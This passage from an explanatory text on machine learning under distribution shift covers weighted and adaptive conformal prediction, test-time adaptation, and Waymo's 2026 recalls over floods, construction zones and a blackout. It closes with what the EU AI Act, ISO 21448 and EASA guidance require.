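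But the proof does need exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 films wouldn't change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but films from an old scanner followed by one from a new scanner generally don't, because the new film's score may tend to be higher. A knee film is worse, since no set of lung diseases can contain the right answer. The knee film in an earlier example got 93% for pneumonia, so the program would return {pneumonia}, as it would for a clear case.

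Even without any shift, the guarantee covers only the average over all films. If nine in ten patients are men, sets that contain the right label for 92% of men and 72% of women meet the 90% target. The errors may also be concentrated in the films that nobody refers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 films, the program returns a single label for 500 and larger sets for the other 500, and that the larger sets always contain the right label. All 100 permitted misses could then be among the single labels, making 20% of them wrong.

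**Weighted conformal prediction.** *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) recovers the guarantee when only the mix of inputs changes. Each calibration film gets a weight of p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is how common such films are now divided by how common they were before. If patients over 65 used to be 50% of the total and are now 80%, their films get a weight of 1.6 and the others get 0.4. The developer then computes q from the weighted scores, with some weight reserved for the new film.

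The guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact and the correct label for a given film has the same probabilities as before. Large weights also reduce the effective sample size. If only 1% of 1,000 calibration films came from patients over 65 and 80% of new films do, ten calibration films carry 80% of the total weight, and the 1,000 are about as informative as 16 equally weighted ones. For a disease or a scanner with no calibration films, the ratio is infinite and weighting can't help.

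**Adaptive conformal prediction** drops the assumption about how the data change but needs correct answers as it goes along. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working miss rate after every input:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size that the developer chooses. With a target α of 0.1 and γ of 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001, so the changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes.

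The working rate can't move far outside the range from zero to one. If it falls below zero, the program returns every label and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the program returns no labels and always misses, so the rate falls. Adding up the adjustments over T inputs therefore shows that the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is limited, whatever happens to the data. In this example, if the working rate starts at 0.1, the gap is at most 0.91/(0.01 × T), or about 0.9 percentage points after 10,000 inputs.

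This guarantee applies to a long-run average, so a system can meet it in unhelpful ways. It might miss badly for a week after a new scanner arrives, then make up for it by listing every disease for every patient. Late diagnoses also delay the correction. The argument fails for wrong-type inputs, because even a set of all the labels can miss when the right answer isn't one of them.

### Adapting to unlabelled data

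A developer may want the model itself to adjust to the new conditions. Many methods, known as test-time adaptation, do this using only the new inputs, without correct labels.

The mildest kind recalculates the model's normalisation. Many networks subtract a feature's average from its value and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. Suppose a feature had an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a new scanner changes these to 6 and 1. A film with a value of 7 is above average for the new scanner, but the old figures give −1.5, which is well below average. The new figures give +1.

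Recalculation works if the scanner caused the change, but it can erase information the model needs if the patients caused it. Suppose the feature measures how cloudy the lungs look, and a batch contains only patients with pneumonia. After recalculation, the average pneumonia patient gets a value of 0, the same as the average patient in a mixed batch.

Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper of the same name, makes small changes to the network so that its predictions have lower entropy, meaning that it becomes more confident. The idea is that models tend to be more accurate when they are confident, so confident predictions on the new data suggest that the model has adjusted well. Tent reduced errors on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of damaged photographs.

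With two classes, if the probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the slope of the entropy with respect to the raw score z is −z p(1 − p). This is negative when z is positive and positive when z is negative, so reducing the entropy for an input pushes its score further from zero. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so wrong answers become more confident as well as right ones. The model can also reach zero entropy by giving every input the same class with complete confidence.

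Adaptation can disable the other safeguards. Suppose the program wrongly reports "normal" with 85% confidence. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.1, it refers the film. If adaptation raises the confidence to 95%, the program gives the same wrong answer without referring the film. Any detector threshold or conformal score the developer set before adaptation may also be wrong.

The lung shadow example in the previous section shows how a sensible adaptation can go wrong. The share of films with a shadow rose from 60% to 84%, which fitted both a label shift and a covariate shift. A program that assumes a label shift can calculate that 90% of patients now have pneumonia. Of every 1,000 patients, 160 have no shadow, and 90 of those would have pneumonia, so the program should report pneumonia for them too. If the assumption is right, this change raises accuracy from 88% to 90%. If the shift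 was a covariate shift, one in eight patients without a shadow still has pneumonia, as before. That is only 20 of the 160, and the same change lowers accuracy from 77% to 65%.

A developer who adapts a model to new inputs can limit the danger by keeping the original model running beside the adapted one and having experts label a random sample of the inputs on which the two models disagree. Full retraining needs many more labels and a new round of tests. These should include tests on the old kinds of input, because a model retrained on scans from a new machine, for example, may do worse on scans from the old one.

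### Waymo and flooded roads

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Recently, some of its cars have failed to recognise a hazard, one detected a hazard but responded wrongly, and others got stuck waiting for human help.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". SFist describes a Waymo that floodwater swept into a creek in San Antonio. This appears to be the same car, although FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* dates the incident to April 21.

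In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the system could slow down for such water on faster roads without stopping. (A recall of this kind doesn't take the cars off the road, according to a correction to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which reported on a later recall.) A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water but responded wrongly.

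Stopping for all water is a poor answer too. FOX 7 Austin reports that in early May a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Under Chow's rule, if losing a car in a flood is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should stop whenever the probability that it can't get through is above 0.1%. It will then stop for many puddles unless it can judge depth well.

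As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive. From April 20, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and several Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that its flood measures were in place but that the streets had flooded before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring uses other inputs besides these alerts, but the case shows that a car whose limits depend on a forecast also needs a safe response for when the forecast is late. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main.

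The cars' behaviour in Atlanta seems to have varied. Quartz (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that an empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped". But one passenger told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. If she is right, the fallback took the car into the hazard. Pulling over is usually safe, but in a flood the nearest place to pull over may also be under water.

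Waymo then suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The suspension in Atlanta lasted about a week. According to a later report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Waymo said that only one car there had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been held up temporarily.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

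The recall over construction zones involved both failed recognition and wrong responses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures.

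On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second would be a wrong response in which a rule that makes sense alone, such as moving away from a hazard, overrides a more important one. The report doesn't give the number of cars with each problem.

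Waymo stopped freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. To address both explanations, the new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible response to an uncertain warning, because a false alarm delays the trip slightly, while failing to slow in a real construction zone could kill a worker. Waymo also made changes to keep cars out of planned closures and to allow more help from remote staff. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

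The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency pointed out that these incidents had followed an earlier restriction and the corrective measures taken after May. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problems.

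Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes after October 1. Three did so on November 9, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. A limit based on a map of planned closures fails in much the same way as one based on flood alerts, because the map can't include a lane that a crew closed an hour ago. Waymo has not explained whether this is what happened on November 9.

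Waymo stopped all driverless freeway service in the US and filed two more recalls on November 19. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still in development, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view.

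Waymo says the construction incidents in November caused no collisions or injuries, and that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. Even if true, neither claim shows whether the June remedy worked. Judging that requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after the update, because a larger fleet on more freeways can have more incidents even at a lower rate. NHTSA is also investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the company said the update was in place.

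### The San Francisco blackout

In December 2025, power cuts in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the road and added to the gridlock. According to SFist, Waymo said that the cars were all sending requests to its control centre to confirm how to proceed at junctions without working lights, and that staff could not keep up. The cars had detected the unusual situation, and requesting human help was reasonable for any one of them, but the fallback failed because so many needed it at once.

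This can happen suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 800 cars and ten staff on duty, and that each request takes one staff member a minute. The staff can then handle 600 requests an hour. If each car normally needs help once every two hours, the fleet makes 400 requests an hour. If a blackout makes each car ask for help after every five minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only ten cars a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 80 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits for the other 75.

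Doubling the staff would only cut the wait to about 35 minutes. The number of requests matters more, and a developer who estimates it from ordinary days will get it badly wrong because the requests are not independent. A single event affects them all, just as a wet windscreen affects both cameras behind it.

Chow's rule has a similar gap, because it uses a fixed penalty, r, for each referral. During a blackout, each new request lengthens the wait for every other car, so r rises with the number of referrals, and the threshold for asking should rise with it. A car that requests help at 5% uncertainty on a normal day might do better during a blackout to treat a junction with unlit signals as an all-way stop and drive on carefully. If it is too uncertain for that, it needs a safe place to wait outside the junction.

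Waymo announced a remedy along these lines in a blog post that month, saying it was giving its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how well the cars handle dark junctions without them.

### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose and the foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate. The developer must monitor the system after sale, and an organisation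 that uses it must suspend it if it may present a risk.

The Act sets no numerical standard for robustness and doesn't specifically require an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. A hospital's X-ray program could meet the Act's robustness requirement with strict input checks and a radiologist who reads every film, if the developer can justify that choice.

The Act also restricts adaptation in use. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Changes made by a system that continues to learn are exempt only if the developer specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. A model that adjusts freely to whatever data arrive would have difficulty meeting these rules.

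These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

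Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these provisions because they have their own approval rules. The EU is supposed to add the Act's requirements to those rules over time. A 2022 EU regulation already requires the system in a fully automated car to detect when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) and to bring the car to a safe state.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken circuit in the camera. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, and keep monitoring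 vehicles on the road to find more. The Waymo that drove into floodwater is a good example of the hazards ISO 21448 covers, since every part of the car seems to have worked as designed. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer demands it, so it has no date of application.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Under the guidance, a system should monitor whether its inputs stay within specified limits, in both range and distribution, and inform the user if they don't. This comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The guidance covers only models frozen before approval, not models that adapt in flight. It is not binding law, but companies use it to agree with EASA on what evidence a system needs. In November 2025 the agency proposed more formal specifications,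 which have no legal effect until it adopts them.
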